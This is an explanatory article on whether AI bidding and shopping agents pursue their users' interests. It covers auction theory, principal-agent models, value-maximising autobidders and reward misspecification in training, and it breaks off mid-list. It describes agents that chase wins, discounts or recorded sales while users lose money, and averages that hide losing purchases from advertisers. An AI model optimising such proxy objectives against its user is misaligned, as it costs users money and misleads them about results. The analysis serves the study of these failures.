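# Whether AI bidding agents pursue what their users want

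## What a bidding agent does for its user

A bidding agent is software that bids, bargains or buys for a person or firm, called the user, who pays for what the agent buys and bears the gain or loss. Online auctions and advertising have relied on such agents for years, and more recently shoppers have begun to use assistants built on language models, which are AI systems that read and write text. The user describes what they want, the agent turns that description into bids or offers, and the market's rules determine who gets what and at what price. An agent can bid or bargain competently and still serve its user badly, because the goal it pursues may differ from the user's.

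### Kinds of agent

The simplest agent in wide use raises a bid up to a maximum, which is the highest price the buyer would pay. eBay's *Automatic bidding* describes an agent that bids just enough to keep the buyer in the lead. It raises the bid by $1 when the current price is between $25 and $99.99, for example, and by $2.50 when it is between $100 and $249.99. Suppose one buyer enters a maximum of $200 and another enters $150. The two agents raise the price until it passes the second buyer's limit, and the first buyer wins at about $152.50, the same price they would have paid with a maximum of $240.

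Advertisers use bidding agents because platforms auction space separately for each search or page view, and no person could bid in every auction by hand. Advertisers used to set a bid for each collection of keywords. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024) explains that with an autobidder, the advertiser states a goal and some limits, and the agent converts them into a bid for each query, using predictions of how the ad will perform there. The oldest product of this kind seeks the most clicks that a daily budget will buy. A newer one takes a target cost per acquisition, which is the average price per sale or sign-up that the advertiser will accept, and seeks as many sales or sign-ups as that average allows. With a target of $50, a viewer with a predicted 2% chance of signing up adds $1 to what the agent may spend. The autobidder may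 belong to the platform that sells the ads or to an outside firm.

The advertiser sees little of the bidding itself. *Truthful Auctions for Automated Bidding in Online Advertising* (2023) describes a cycle in which the advertiser checks running totals, such as money spent, clicks and average costs, and then adjusts the settings. Advertisers judge the agent on those totals and do not examine individual auctions.

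Language-model agents take instructions in ordinary words and can act where there is no auction. Meta launched one, Muse, in September 2026, and says more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada created a Muse agent in the first month and a half. In NEPM's *AI agents can save you money* (2026), a retired man in Houston describes using his. With access to his inbox, Muse found that a store had cut the price of shirts he had already bought. When the store refused to match the lower price, Muse suggested wording to request a one-time exception, and he got $54.11 back. He also used Muse to cancel one subscription by phone and negotiate a lower price on another, which saved him about $500 a year.

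To buy a gift through such an agent, a user starts by giving it details such as a budget and the recipient's age and tastes, according to The Business Times' *Who picked this gift?* (2026). Some agents can also pay. OpenAI's Wallet, unveiled in November 2026, lets agents complete a transaction within limits that the customer sets, according to Wahba's *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (2026). But only 31% of consumers in a survey by the identity-management company Okta said they were likely to let an agent complete a purchase without reviewing it first, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026).

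### From value to price

These agents differ a great deal as software, but the same chain runs through all of them. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, sets it out formally, and for a single item it comes to four steps:

1. The user has a value v, the most the item is worth to them in money. Only the user knows it.
2. The user gives the agent a report t. On eBay the report is a maximum price, for an autobidder it is a budget or a target, and for a shopping assistant it may be a few sentences.
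3. The agent turns the report into a bid b. Dube writes this as b = π(t), where π is a fixed rule that assigns a bid to every possible report.
4. The rules of the market turn everyone's bids into an outcome and a price.

The user's surplus is v minus the price if the user gets the item, and zero if not. After delegating, the user can influence the surplus only through the report. The user can't get the agent to place a bid that no report would lead to, even if that bid would have given a higher surplus.

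A user's instructions to a bidding agent can leave out information about what the user wants. A maximum bid on eBay gives the agent about all it needs to bid on one item. A target cost per acquisition leaves out most of what an advertiser knows about its own business, and a request such as "a good television for under $600" leaves out nearly everything about the television.

### First-price and second-price auctions

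Which bid is best for the user depends on how the auction sets the price. Most of the theory covers two formats, in which each bidder submits one bid and the highest bidder wins. Garg's *Networks and Markets* gives an example with bids of 10, 15 and 12. The bidder who offered 15 wins in either format, paying 15 in a first-price auction and 12, the second-highest bid, in a second-price auction. eBay's procedure is close to second-price, since the winner pays roughly one bid increment more than the runner-up's limit. Google moved its advertising exchange to first-price auctions in 2019.

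Suppose an item is worth 200 to the user, and the only rival's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 300. The chance that a bid of b wins, F(b), is then b/300, so a bid of 150 wins half the time.

In the second-price auction, the user should bid exactly 200. If the rival bids 150, any higher bid wins the item for 150 and leaves a surplus of 50, while a bid of 140 would lose the item and the surplus. If the rival bids 230, winning would mean paying 230 for something worth 200, so the user does better to lose. A bid of 200 therefore wins exactly when winning is profitable. The user's own bid doesn't affect the price after a win, so the user gains nothing by bidding lower. This holds however the rival chooses its bids, so game theorists call bidding one's value a (weakly) dominant strategy, meaning that no other bid ever does better.

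In the first-price auction the same bid earns nothing. A user who bids 200 wins two times in three, pays 200 each time for an item worth 200, and ends up where they started. To earn anything the user must bid below the value, which economists call shading the bid. A lower bid keeps more money after a win but wins less often. The expected surplus is the gain from winning multiplied by the chance of winning:

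(v − b)F(b)

With the numbers above, the expected surplus is (200 − b) × b/300. Its slope is (200 − 2b)/300, so it rises until b = 100 and falls after that. The best bid is therefore 100, which wins one time in three and gains 100 when it wins, for an expected surplus of 33.3.

| Bid | Chance of winning | Expected surplus, first-price | Expected surplus, second-price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.7% | 25.0 | 29.2 |
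| 100 | 33.3% | 33.3 | 50.0 |
| 150 | 50.0% | 25.0 | 62.5 |
| 200 | 66.7% | 0 | 66.7 |
| 250 | 83.3% | −41.7 | 62.5 |

The second-price column adds up the gain over every rival bid the user would beat. At a bid of 200, the user wins two times in three and pays 100 on average, so the expected surplus is 66.7.

The table is useful for comparing bids within one column, but the difference between 66.7 and 33.3 is not a reason for users to prefer second-price auctions. The example holds the rival's behaviour fixed, and a real rival would shade its bids in a first-price auction too. Garg notes that under standard assumptions the two formats bring the seller the same expected revenue.

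The auction format does affect which agent serves the user well. An agent that bids whatever value the user reports is ideal in a second-price auction. In a first-price auction, it gains an honest user nothing, because a winning user pays their full value. A user who values the item at 200 would do better to report 100.

### Principals and agents

Economists worried about this kind of delegation long before software could bid. They call the party who delegates the principal and the party who acts the agent. Stocker and Lehr (2025) write in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* that the principal-agent problem arises because the principal relies on agents who have their own goals and whom the principal can monitor and control only imperfectly. One common cause is that the agent knows things the principal does not.

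A collector might send a dealer to bid on a painting and pay the dealer a percentage of the final price, so the dealer earns more when the price is high. If the dealer pays nearly the collector's limit and says there was strong competition, the collector can't check whether that is true. This problem arises only when the dealer's goal differs from the collector's and the collector can't watch the sale and object. The usual remedy with a hired human is to change the pay, for instance by giving the dealer a share of whatever is left under the limit.

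Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024), in *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, argue that economists should model a language model much like a human consultant, with its own information, possible actions and preferences. By preferences they mean only that the system acts as though it were maximising something. The user does not directly control these preferences, which come from training, fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose) and the software around the model. These preferences may favour a proxy objective, a measurable goal that stands in for the user's surplus.

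The AI in their model differs from a human consultant in two ways. A consultant who works on part of a project may care whether the whole project succeeds, if only because success looks good on a résumé. The AI has no stake in what happens after the conversation ends, so its preferences can depend on the exchange with the user and on facts about the world, but not on how the user's decision turns out. They also assume that money cannot motivate the AI. A commission that would align the dealer's interests with the client's gives a language model no reason to bid differently, although it may well give one to the company that trains or runs the model.

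The model fits some agents better than others. Immorlica and colleagues had advisers in mind, whose users can veto any step that has real consequences. The model is a weaker fit for a shopping agent with authority to pay, because the user can only set limits beforehand and inspect the purchase afterwards. It fits autobidders least well, because they adjust to prices and results as the auctions proceed. A collector can at least guess at a dealer's interests, but with all three kinds of software, someone chose the goal or trained it in, and Stocker and Lehr observe that this is usually someone other than the user.

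### Aim and skill

An agent that buys badly may have pursued the wrong goal, or pursued the right one incompetently. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) formalize this distinction in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. In a delegation game, several users each hand their decisions to an agent, and the agents then deal with one another. Each outcome has one payoff for the agent and another for its user. The paper's example is a pair of self-driving cars choosing between a motorway and a beachfront road. A car has the wrong goal if it takes the motorway although its passenger prefers the scenic route, and it lacks skill if it takes the beachfront road because it cannot work out the best route.

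Sourbut and colleagues call the first quality "alignment" and measure it by comparing the agent's payoffs with the user's across all outcomes, after putting both on a common scale. The measure is 1 when the two have identical preferences and 0 when they have opposite ones. They call skill "capability" and measure it as the fraction of the distance from the agent's worst attainable result to its best that the agent covers, given what the others do. Because results are counted by the agent's own payoffs, capability doesn't measure whether the user benefits. They prove that any level of alignment can occur with any level of capability.

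Separating an agent's aim from its skill matters because more skill helps the user only if the aim is close enough to right. In the first-price example, suppose an agent may bid anything from 0 to 200 and bids 150. If it seeks the user's surplus, it has obtained 25 out of a possible 33.3, a skill of 0.75. If it instead seeks to win as often as possible, it wins half the time when it could have won two-thirds of the time, which is also a skill of 0.75. The user earns 25 in both cases. If an engineer then perfects the agent's skill, the surplus-seeking agent will lower its bid to 100 and earn the user 33.3, while the win-seeking agent will raise its bid to 200 and earn the user nothing.

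An AI that pursues its user's goal can be worth using even if it sometimes makes mistakes. Immorlica and colleagues describe someone choosing between two styles for an email. The right style has a payoff of 5 and the wrong one a payoff of −10. Working out the answer alone takes effort worth 4, leaving a net gain of 1. Consulting an AI that is right 90% of the time reduces the payoff by 1, so the expected net gain is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 2.5. The user is better off on average with the AI, despite choosing the wrong style more often than when working alone.

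When there are several users, they can also lose out because their agents fail to cooperate. In the example with the cars, a car that has a road to itself gets 6 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront. If both take the motorway, congestion cuts each car's payoff to 3; if both take the beachfront, each gets 0. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both go there and get a total of 6, instead of the 8 they would get by splitting up. Sourbut and colleagues show that such losses can be nearly as large as the game permits even when every agent is perfectly aligned with its user and has perfect individual skill. Their main theorem gives an upper bound on the users' average loss relative to the best outcome available to them. The bound rises with misalignment and with lack of skill, including skill at cooperating, and it includes a term that is zero when the agents' stakes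 are proportional to their users'.

They also simulated randomly generated games, varying one measure at a time and holding the others at 0.9. The users' average payoff rose with every measure, and alignment made more difference than skill. The researchers attribute this ranking to how easy it is to coordinate in small games, and these had only about ten outcomes each, so it may not carry over to a real market.

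The two failures are harder to tell apart in a real agent. Visa sent 22 shopping agents on 15 trips each to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Wahba reports that only 57% of the trips led to a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misunderstood the shopper's preferences or did not know what to ask, such as whether the television had to work for gaming. By the definitions of Sourbut and colleagues, this may be a failure of aim, though most people would call it incompetence, because an agent with the wrong idea of what the shopper wants can pursue that idea skilfully. Asking the shopper a question might have helped in those cases, while a better search would not have.

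## Objectives that replace the user's benefit

An agent that seeks its user's surplus needs to know what each item is worth to the user in money. Developers often give agents a goal that is easier to measure, such as winning auctions, buying as many clicks or sales as a budget allows, closing deals or obtaining large discounts. Each goal leads to a particular bid, and comparing that bid with the one that is best for the user shows how much surplus the user loses.

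In the earlier example of a first-price auction, the item is worth 200 to the user and the only rival's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 300. The best bid is 100, which gives an expected surplus of 33.3.

### Winning as often as possible

A higher bid always raises the chance of winning, so an agent that cares only about winning bids as high as its instructions permit. If the user forbids it to pay more than the item's value of 200, it bids 200 and the user gains nothing. With no limit, it bids 300, wins every time and loses the user 100 on each purchase.

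A budget is a poor substitute for a bid limit set at the item's value. An agent told to win with a budget of 250 will bid 250, for an expected loss of 41.7, so the user would do better to stay out of the auction.

In a second-price auction, the goal of winning does no harm as long as the ceiling equals the item's value to the user. The win-seeking agent bids 200 because it isn't allowed to bid more, and 200 is also the best bid for the user's surplus. eBay's agent works roughly this way. Without the ceiling, the win-seeking agent bids 300 and, on average, pays 150 and earns the user 50 instead of 66.7.

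### A bonus for each win

An agent can also care about both the price and the win. Suppose it counts each win as worth an extra k, on top of the item's value. A developer might add such a bonus on purpose, training might instil it by accident, or a fee for each win might have the same effect. The agent then maximises

(v + k − b)F(b)

With F(b) = b/300, the slope of this expression is (v + k − 2b)/300, which is zero at b = (v + k)/2. The agent bids as though the item were worth v + k. If k is 60, it bids 130, wins 43% of the time and earns the user 70 per win, for an expected surplus of 30.3.

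The user's expected surplus from a bid b is (v − b)F(b). At the agent's bid, the user gains (v − k)/2 per win and wins with probability (v + k)/600, so the expected surplus is (v² − k²)/1200. For any k, the bonus therefore costs the user k²/1200 on average, and doubling k quadruples the loss.

| What the agent seeks | Bid | Chance of winning | User's expected surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus | 100 | 33.3% | 33.3 |
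| Surplus plus 20 per win | 110 | 36.7% | 33.0 |
| Surplus plus 60 per win | 130 | 43.3% | 30.3 |
| Surplus plus 100 per win | 150 | 50.0% | 25.0 |
| Most wins, never paying above value | 200 | 66.7% | 0 |
| Most wins within a budget of 250 | 250 | 83.3% | −41.7 |
| Most wins, no limit | 300 | 100% | −100 |

A small bonus costs the user little because the extra wins nearly offset the higher price. When the agent raises its bid from 100 to 110, the extra wins bring the user 3.0, and the higher price on the wins it would have had anyway costs 3.3. When it goes from 190 to 200, the extra wins bring nothing and the higher price costs 6.3. The exact formula depends on the rival's bids being spread evenly, but the surplus curve is flat at its peak for any smooth spread, so small biases cost little in those cases too.

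The loss also grows with the square of k in the second-price auction, where the agent bids v + k. With a bonus of 60 it bids 260, so it also wins when the price is between 200 and 260. This happens in one auction in five, and the user loses 30 on average each time, so the bonus costs the user 6 out of 66.7.

A fixed bonus of 60 costs the user the same 3.0 whether the item is worth 200 or 20, but the user could expect to gain at most 0.3 on the cheaper item. The agent bids 40 for that item, twice what the item is worth, and loses money whenever it wins. A bonus proportional to value costs the user less on the cheaper item. An agent that counts a win as worth 1.3 times the item's value also bids 130 for the item worth 200, but only 13 for the item worth 20. Discounting money has the same effect as a proportional bonus. Aggarwal and colleagues describe a hybrid objective in which the agent subtracts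 only a fraction λ of what it pays. In the running example, such an agent bids v/(2λ), so if it counts each dollar spent as 50 cents, it bids the full 200 for the item worth 200 and leaves the user no surplus.

People bid as though they received a bonus of this kind. In *Allotment in First-Price Auctions*, Corazzini, Galavotti and colleagues (2016) ran first-price auctions in which pairs of students bid for an item whose value to each was drawn at random from 0 to 200. If both bidders care only about expected earnings, each should bid half their value, but 89% of the bids were higher than that. One explanation is "joy of winning", a benefit from the win itself, which the researchers model as a proportional bonus. *Auctions with Anticipated Emotions*, by Schmitz and Roider, shows that the good or bad feelings bidders expect from winning or losing in itself can explain both overbidding in second-price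 auctions and the more mixed pattern in first-price ones.

The other leading explanation is risk aversion. A cautious bidder will pay more to reduce the chance of winning nothing. Suppose a user values a gain at its square root, so that a gain of 100 is only twice as good as a gain of 25. In the running example, that user's best bid is 133. An agent that bids 130 may be biased towards winning, or it may be bidding almost optimally for a cautious user, and the bid alone isn't enough to tell which.

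Corazzini and colleagues split the item into two identical units in some sessions to distinguish between the explanations. The share of bids above half the value fell to 79% when one auction sold both units and to 83% when two auctions ran side by side. Joy of winning predicts less overbidding after a split if the thrill comes mainly from the first unit. Most participants also bid different amounts for the two identical units, but risk aversion predicts that too, so the experiment doesn't show how much each motive contributes.

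### The most value within a limit

Autobidders usually pursue a goal that leaves price out of the objective and puts it into a limit. Economists call a bidder with this goal a value maximiser. The "value" here is often a number of clicks or sales, with no attempt to convert it into money. For an autobidder that seeks sales, write vⱼ for the number of sales it expects from winning auction j (0.02 for a viewer with a 2% chance of buying), pⱼ for the price, and xⱼ for 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. With a budget B and a target cost per acquisition T, the agent's problem is to

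maximise Σ vⱼxⱼ
subject to Σ pⱼxⱼ ≤ B and Σ pⱼxⱼ ≤ T × Σ vⱼxⱼ

The second limit caps total spending at T dollars per expected sale. If a sale is worth s dollars to the advertiser, a surplus-seeking agent would instead maximise Σ (s·vⱼ − pⱼ)xⱼ. The value maximiser's problem does not include s, and its objective gives no weight to unspent money.

Aggarwal and colleagues derive the resulting bids for second-price auctions and others in which a surplus-seeker should bid its value. When only the average-cost target restricts the agent, its best bid is

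bⱼ = (T + 1/α)vⱼ

Here α is the number of extra sales the agent could buy if the target allowed one more dollar of spending. Since 1/α is positive, the agent bids more than T for each expected sale. The average cost per sale can still stay within T because sales that cost less than T offset those that cost more.

*Neural Auction* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) defines a value maximiser for a single auction as an agent that seeks the most value at a price no higher than its maximum, and chooses the lower price only between outcomes of equal value. In the running first-price example, where the maximum is 200, this agent can't see the rival's bid in advance, so it bids 200, as the win-seeking agent does.

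Human bidders pursued this goal long before autobidders did. *A principal-agent model of bidding firms in multi-unit auctions* (Bichler and Paulsen, 2018) describes government auctions of radio spectrum, in which a telephone company's board wants profit but its managers want to win the most valuable licences. The board usually leaves the cost of spectrum out of the results that determine managers' bonuses. More spectrum helps the marketing chief advertise a faster network and lets the technical chief build fewer cell sites, so managers try to "win within budget". Someone bidding for mineral leases may likewise feel that their job is to increase the firm's proven reserves, whatever the effect on its profit.

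The difference can change which items a firm bids for, as well as how much it pays. Bichler and Paulsen study two firms that compete for two identical licences, where the second licence adds less value than the first. Suppose one licence is worth $10 million to either firm and a pair is worth $15 million. The licences are then worth $20 million in total if each firm takes one, but only $15 million if one firm takes both. Boards that bid for themselves could settle on taking one licence each. When managers with budgets bid instead, the first-price version of the model has only one equilibrium, or set of strategies from which no manager gains by departing. In that equilibrium, both managers bid only for the pair, so one firm overpays for a second licence of little value to it and the other firm gets nothing.

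The value maximiser remains the standard model for software. *Auto-Bidding with Disentangled Advertiser Profiles and Train-Free Adaptation* (2026) has its agent accumulate as much value as possible within a budget and other limits, commonly including a target cost per acquisition. *Auto-bidding under Return-on-Spend Constraints with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) instead uses a minimum ratio of value to spending. It also covers cases where the agent doesn't know an ad's value when it bids, because a sale may come only later. The agent then relies on predictions, so an average ratio that appears to meet the minimum during the day may turn out not to once the sales come in.

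### How an average hides bad purchases

Suppose an advertiser earns $12 from each sale, before paying for the ad, and sets a target average cost of $10 per sale. The autobidder can buy 100 sales at $5 each and another 50 at $20 each. If it buys them all, it spends $1,500 on 150 sales, an average of $10 each, so it has done what the advertiser asked.

The first 100 sales earn the advertiser $700. The other 50 lose $8 each, or $400 in total, which cuts the surplus to $300. The advertiser sees only totals, which show 50% more sales at an average cost below what a sale is worth, so it can't tell that a third of the sales lost money.

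A target of $10 is a natural choice for this advertiser. *AiAds* (2019), which describes an automated advertising system for search engines, shows how a target can come out of an aim that began as profit. The advertiser's profit is

(worth of an acquisition − cost per acquisition) × number of acquisitions

and the advertiser also requires a minimum return on investment, which is profit divided by spending. With a worth of $12 and a required return of 20%, the most the advertiser can pay on average is 12/1.2, or $10. *AiAds* then concludes that the platform should deliver as many acquisitions as possible under that target.

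The last step removes the advertiser's profit from the agent's goal. As the agent buys more acquisitions, the cheapest opportunities run out and the average cost rises, so profit can fall even while the average cost is below the $12 that each acquisition is worth. In the example, profit falls from (12 − 5) × 100 = $700 to (12 − 10) × 150 = $300. The return on investment falls from 140% to 20%, which still satisfies the advertiser's requirement.

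A surplus-seeking agent would limit marginal cost, the cost of each additional sale, to $12. *Mechanism Design for Value Maximizers* (2016) notes that a limit on marginal cost would suit an advertiser who wants the most profit. In a second-price auction, the agent can apply this limit by bidding $12 times the expected number of sales. It would buy the first 100 sales but not the other 50.

An advertiser can get the same result from an average-cost agent by choosing the right target, but that target depends on the prices of all the available ads. In the example it is $5. It would be different if costs rose steadily, so that the tenth sale cost about $1 and the hundredth about $10. The advertiser should then stop at 120 sales, when the next one would cost about $12. The average cost at that point is $6, which is the right target, and the surplus is $720. If the advertiser instead sets the target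 at $12, the full value of a sale, the agent buys 240 sales, the last of which costs about $24, and there is no surplus. Bidding 200 for an item worth 200 in the first-price auction also leaves no surplus.

The advertiser can estimate the marginal cost by changing the target and comparing total spending and sales. In the example with two groups of sales, raising the target from $5 to $10 increases spending by $1,000 and sales by 50, so the additional sales cost $20 each. The comparison works only if demand and competition stay the same between the two periods, or if the advertiser runs both targets at once on similar audiences.

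### Deals closed and discounts

Bargaining has its own versions of these goals. Suppose an agent makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer for an item worth 200 to its user, and the lowest price the seller will accept is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300. An offer of b is accepted with probability b/300 and costs the user b if accepted. This is the same problem as the first-price auction, so the best offer is 100.

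An agent that tries to close as many deals as possible offers 200, which leaves the user with no surplus. If the two sides can exchange several offers, the same goal makes the agent concede too soon, because failed talks defeat its goal while a high price doesn't affect it. A selling agent with this goal would accept too little.

Measuring the agent by its discount off the list price looks like a remedy, since the agent then has a reason to push the price down. Write L for the list price, and count a failed negotiation as a discount of zero. The agent maximises the expected discount in dollars:

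(L − b)F(b)

An agent that seeks discounts maximizes what the user's expected surplus would be if the item were worth its list price. With a list price of 300, it offers 150 and earns the user an expected 25, just as it would with a bonus of 100 for each win.

The seller can exploit this by raising the list price. If the list price rises to 400 and the seller would still accept the same prices as before, the agent offers 200 and the user's surplus falls to zero. At a list price of 500, the agent offers 250, which is more than the item is worth to the user, and still counts the purchase as half off.

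The goal also distorts the choice between items. Suppose one television is worth $300 to the user, has a list price of $250 and sells for $240. Another is worth $310, has a list price of $500 and sells for $325. The first gives a surplus of $60 and a discount of 4%. The second gives a loss of $15 and a discount of 35%, so the agent buys the second. An agent that values only discounts also has no reason to buy anything at full price, even an item worth $200 to the user with a firm price of $150.

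Discounts are a reasonable measure of the user's benefit when the user has already decided to buy a particular item, the seller can't adjust the list price in response, and the negotiation is sure to end in a purchase. Under those conditions, each extra dollar off the price adds a dollar to the user's surplus.

### When a target suits the user

A goal that leaves out part of the surplus can still lead to the right purchases. If a finance department fixes an advertising budget and the money runs out while profitable ads remain, a value maximiser and a surplus-seeker buy the same ads in second-price auctions. A value maximiser ranks ads by expected sales per dollar. A surplus-seeker ranks them by profit per dollar, which is what a sale is worth times expected sales per dollar, minus 1. Both rankings give the same order, and both agents buy from the top until the budget is gone. With $500 to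 spend in the example above, each buys the 100 sales at $5.

The two agents behave differently when the budget is larger than the surplus-seeker wants to spend. With $1,500, the value maximiser buys all 150 sales, while the surplus-seeker buys 100 and returns $1,000. A marketing department that loses any money it doesn't spend may prefer the value maximiser. But that agent leaves the firm as a whole $400 worse off, so whether it serves its user depends on whether the user is the department or the firm.

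A user may also be unable to state values in money. Aggarwal and colleagues say value maximisation appeals partly for this reason, since an advertiser may know that it wants sign-ups without knowing what one is worth. Such an advertiser can still limit its exposure with a budget. An average-cost target helps less than it seems to, because an advertiser who wants profit must know both what a sale is worth and how costs rise with volume to choose a good target. A limit on marginal cost requires only the worth of a sale, but the advertiser can more easily check an average against the bill.

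In other cases the user wants the wins themselves. Companies that advertise to build a brand seek awareness and long-term growth, and *Mechanism Design for Value Maximizers* treats cost only as a limit on pursuing them. Corazzini and colleagues point out that winning a contract can improve a firm's reputation, teach it something useful or keep its equipment from standing idle. If a win brings the user 60 in such benefits, the item is worth 260 to the user, and the agent that bids 130 is right. It earns the user 56.3, while an agent that ignored the benefits and bid 100 would earn 53.3. An agent that follows the same formula can therefore be biased for one user and loyal to another, meaning that it picks the best action open to it for that user.

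It is less clear how many advertisers want value maximisation. *Mechanism Design for Value Maximizers* argues that even performance advertisers, who look for immediate sales, rarely maximise profit, perhaps because companies also care about revenue and margins. Liu and colleagues report that advertisers on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, seek the most clicks or sales under limits on what they pay. But Liu and colleagues identify these advertisers by the bidding products they use, and those products let advertisers set bid ceilings, budgets and average costs. An advertiser who wanted to maximise profit would have to choose among the same settings. Platforms have their own reasons for offering these settings, so the choice is weak evidence of what the advertiser would prefer.

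Even an advertiser who wants profit can gain from a target-based agent if it fears that the platform will change the auction rules afterwards, according to an earlier result by Mehta and Perlroth cited in *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth, 2024). This is plausibly because a platform that knows what each sale is worth to an advertiser could change its prices to capture most of that value. An average-cost target limits what the advertiser pays under any pricing rule, though a target set too high gives little protection.

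## How training teaches the wrong objective

Advertisers can see a target they type in, but many bidding agents get their goal less directly. Developers train them on past results, and the agents learn to do whatever scored well. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that brought a high reward. Researchers call the resulting rule for choosing bids the policy. If the reward differs from what the user wants, a fault known as reward misspecification, training makes the agent better at the wrong task.

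### From auction logs to a policy

For an advertising agent, training usually goes as follows:

1. A log records each auction: what the agent knew about the viewer, what it bid, whether it won, what it paid, and any click or sale that followed.
2. The developers' software computes a reward from those records.
3. The training algorithm changes the policy so that bids that preceded a high reward become more likely. The process repeats with new logs or with a simulator built from old ones.

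Suppose the agent bid high for past customers on Monday and recorded 30 sales, then bid high for newcomers on Tuesday and recorded 12 for the same money. The algorithm shifts the policy towards past customers, regardless of why either group bought.

*Enhancing Generative Auto-bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search* (2025) trains its agent on records of earlier campaigns, including one set of 200,000 bidding histories from 10,000 advertisers. It measures performance by gross merchandise value, which is the total price of the goods sold, and also by the number of ad views won, the cost, and the ratio of merchandise value to cost. A typical reward for a campaign with a budget B is therefore

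R = Σ gⱼxⱼ, subject to Σ pⱼxⱼ ≤ B

This is the value maximiser's objective from the previous section, with expected sales replaced by gⱼ, the merchandise value credited to ad view j.

This reward leaves out the cost of supplying the goods, the value of unspent money, returned purchases, and sales that would have happened without the ad. Suppose a campaign costs $300 and records $1,500 of sales, so the ratio of merchandise value to cost is 5. If the goods cost $1,300 to supply, the advertiser has lost $100. If half of those sales would have happened anyway, the ads added only $750 of sales on goods that cost $650, and the loss is $200.

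These omissions remain even if a model predicts the recorded results more accurately. The 2025 work also trains an evaluator, a model that scores bidding histories, and tests it by repeatedly fitting it to four-fifths of the data and checking it on the rest. This is a sensible test of whether the evaluator can predict the recorded results, but it can't show whether those results measure what the advertiser gained.

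### Sales that would have happened anyway

Suppose each sale earns an advertiser $50 before the cost of the ad. A regular customer has a 10% chance of buying after seeing the ad and a 9% chance without it. A newcomer has a 2% chance after seeing it and no chance without it. Based on recorded sales, showing the ad appears to be worth $5 for the regular customer and $1 for the newcomer, but it adds $0.50 for the regular customer and $1 for the newcomer. An agent trained on recorded sales will pay $3 to show the ad to the regular customer, and the advertiser will lose $2.50 on average.

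Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) measured the size of this error at eBay in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*. eBay bought search ads on more than 100 million keywords and keyword combinations, using software that updated its bids daily. In March 2012 it stopped buying ads on searches for its own name on Yahoo's and Microsoft's search engines, but kept buying them on Google for comparison. Unpaid search results replaced 99.5% of the traffic from the ads it had stopped buying.

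People who search for "eBay" are already trying to reach the site, so the researchers also tested other keywords. For 60 days, eBay stopped bidding on those keywords on Google in randomly selected parts of the United States that accounted for about 30% of its US traffic. The researchers estimated that the ads had raised sales by 0.66%, which was too little to distinguish from zero. The implied return on the advertising was −63% (95% confidence interval −124% to −3%), so each dollar spent brought in about 37 cents of extra revenue.

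Estimates from ordinary records had been much higher. When the researchers compared sales with advertising spending, they got a return of over 4,100%, and adjusting for region and date still left it above 1,600%. eBay spent more on ads when and where people were already looking for things to buy, so sales would have risen with spending even if the ads had no effect.

The ads attracted new users and people who seldom bought on eBay, but most of the spending went on frequent buyers, whose purchases barely changed. A little-known shop might see a much better return, since fewer of its customers would find it without ads. The experiment didn't involve training an agent by reinforcement learning, but an agent trained on the same records would have learned to buy more of the ads.

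### Overestimates win auctions

An agent can also bid badly because it estimates values imperfectly. Suppose every ad view is worth 100 cents to the user, and the agent's estimate is equally likely to be 70, 100 or 130, so it is right on average. If the best rival in a second-price auction always bids 110, an agent that bids its estimate wins only when the estimate is 130. It then pays 110 for something worth 100, so it loses 10 cents on every win but calculates a gain of 20.

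Competition makes this worse when the bidders are all estimating the same value. If five bidders make independent estimates of this kind, at least two estimate 130 in 54% of auctions, and the winner then pays 130. Economists call this the winner's curse.

An agent can reduce the error by moving each estimate towards the average. If true values vary as much as the estimates err, and both follow a bell curve, the best guess is halfway between the estimate and the average, so an estimate of 130 becomes 115 when the average is 100. An agent that bids these corrected figures doesn't overpay on average in a second-price auction, unless its rivals know something about the view that it doesn't. To make the correction, the agent needs to know roughly how large the errors are, which is hardest to estimate for new products and unusual viewers.

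Aggarwal and colleagues explain that advertising agents usually get their value estimates from prediction models trained offline, often on data from many advertisers. If developers compute the reward from those predictions instead of from later sales, the money-losing purchase at 110 counts as a success, and the agent learns to make more purchases like it.

Choosing among trained policies causes the same problem. Suppose 100 policies are equally good and an evaluator scores each with a random error whose standard deviation is 5%. The policy with the highest score will look about 12.5% better than it is. With 10,000 equally good policies, the overestimate rises to about 19%, even though the chosen policy is no better.

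### What a lost auction leaves out

Recorded results also depend on which bids the agent placed. In the running first-price example, the best bid is 100. An agent that has always bid 50 wins one time in six, and from each loss it learns only that the rival bid more than 50. Its log contains no evidence that bidding 100 would win twice as often and earn the user more.

The problem is much easier if the auction reveals the highest competing bid afterwards, because the agent can then work out what any other bid would have earned. Aggarwal and colleagues compare methods by their guarantees on regret, the gap between what an agent earned and what the best alternative would have earned. A general-purpose method that treats every possible bid as a separate option has a regret bound that grows with m^(2/3), where m is the number of auctions. When the auction reveals competing bids, and values and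 competing bids come from fixed, independent distributions, a better algorithm has a bound that grows roughly with √m. For a million auctions, m^(2/3) is 10,000 and √m is 1,000, but the bounds also include constants that differ between the methods.

The price of a lost ad view doesn't show what the view was worth, because the viewer never saw the user's ad and the log can't show whether it would have persuaded them. An agent that never wins in the mornings records no morning sales, and a new policy trained on its log will keep avoiding mornings. The agent can collect the missing data by occasionally bidding more than seems wise, at the user's expense. Some offline training methods instead keep the new policy close to the bids in the log, which prevents extreme bids but preserves the old agent's gaps in experience.

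### Optimising an incomplete reward

More data and better estimates can reduce some of these errors, but they don't help with things the reward omits altogether. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse what happens when an agent optimises such a reward without interruption. Their model has the following parts:

- The user cares about L features of the world, and the user's benefit U rises with each of them.
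- Resources are limited, so at some point the agent can increase one feature only by reducing another. Each feature has a lowest possible level.
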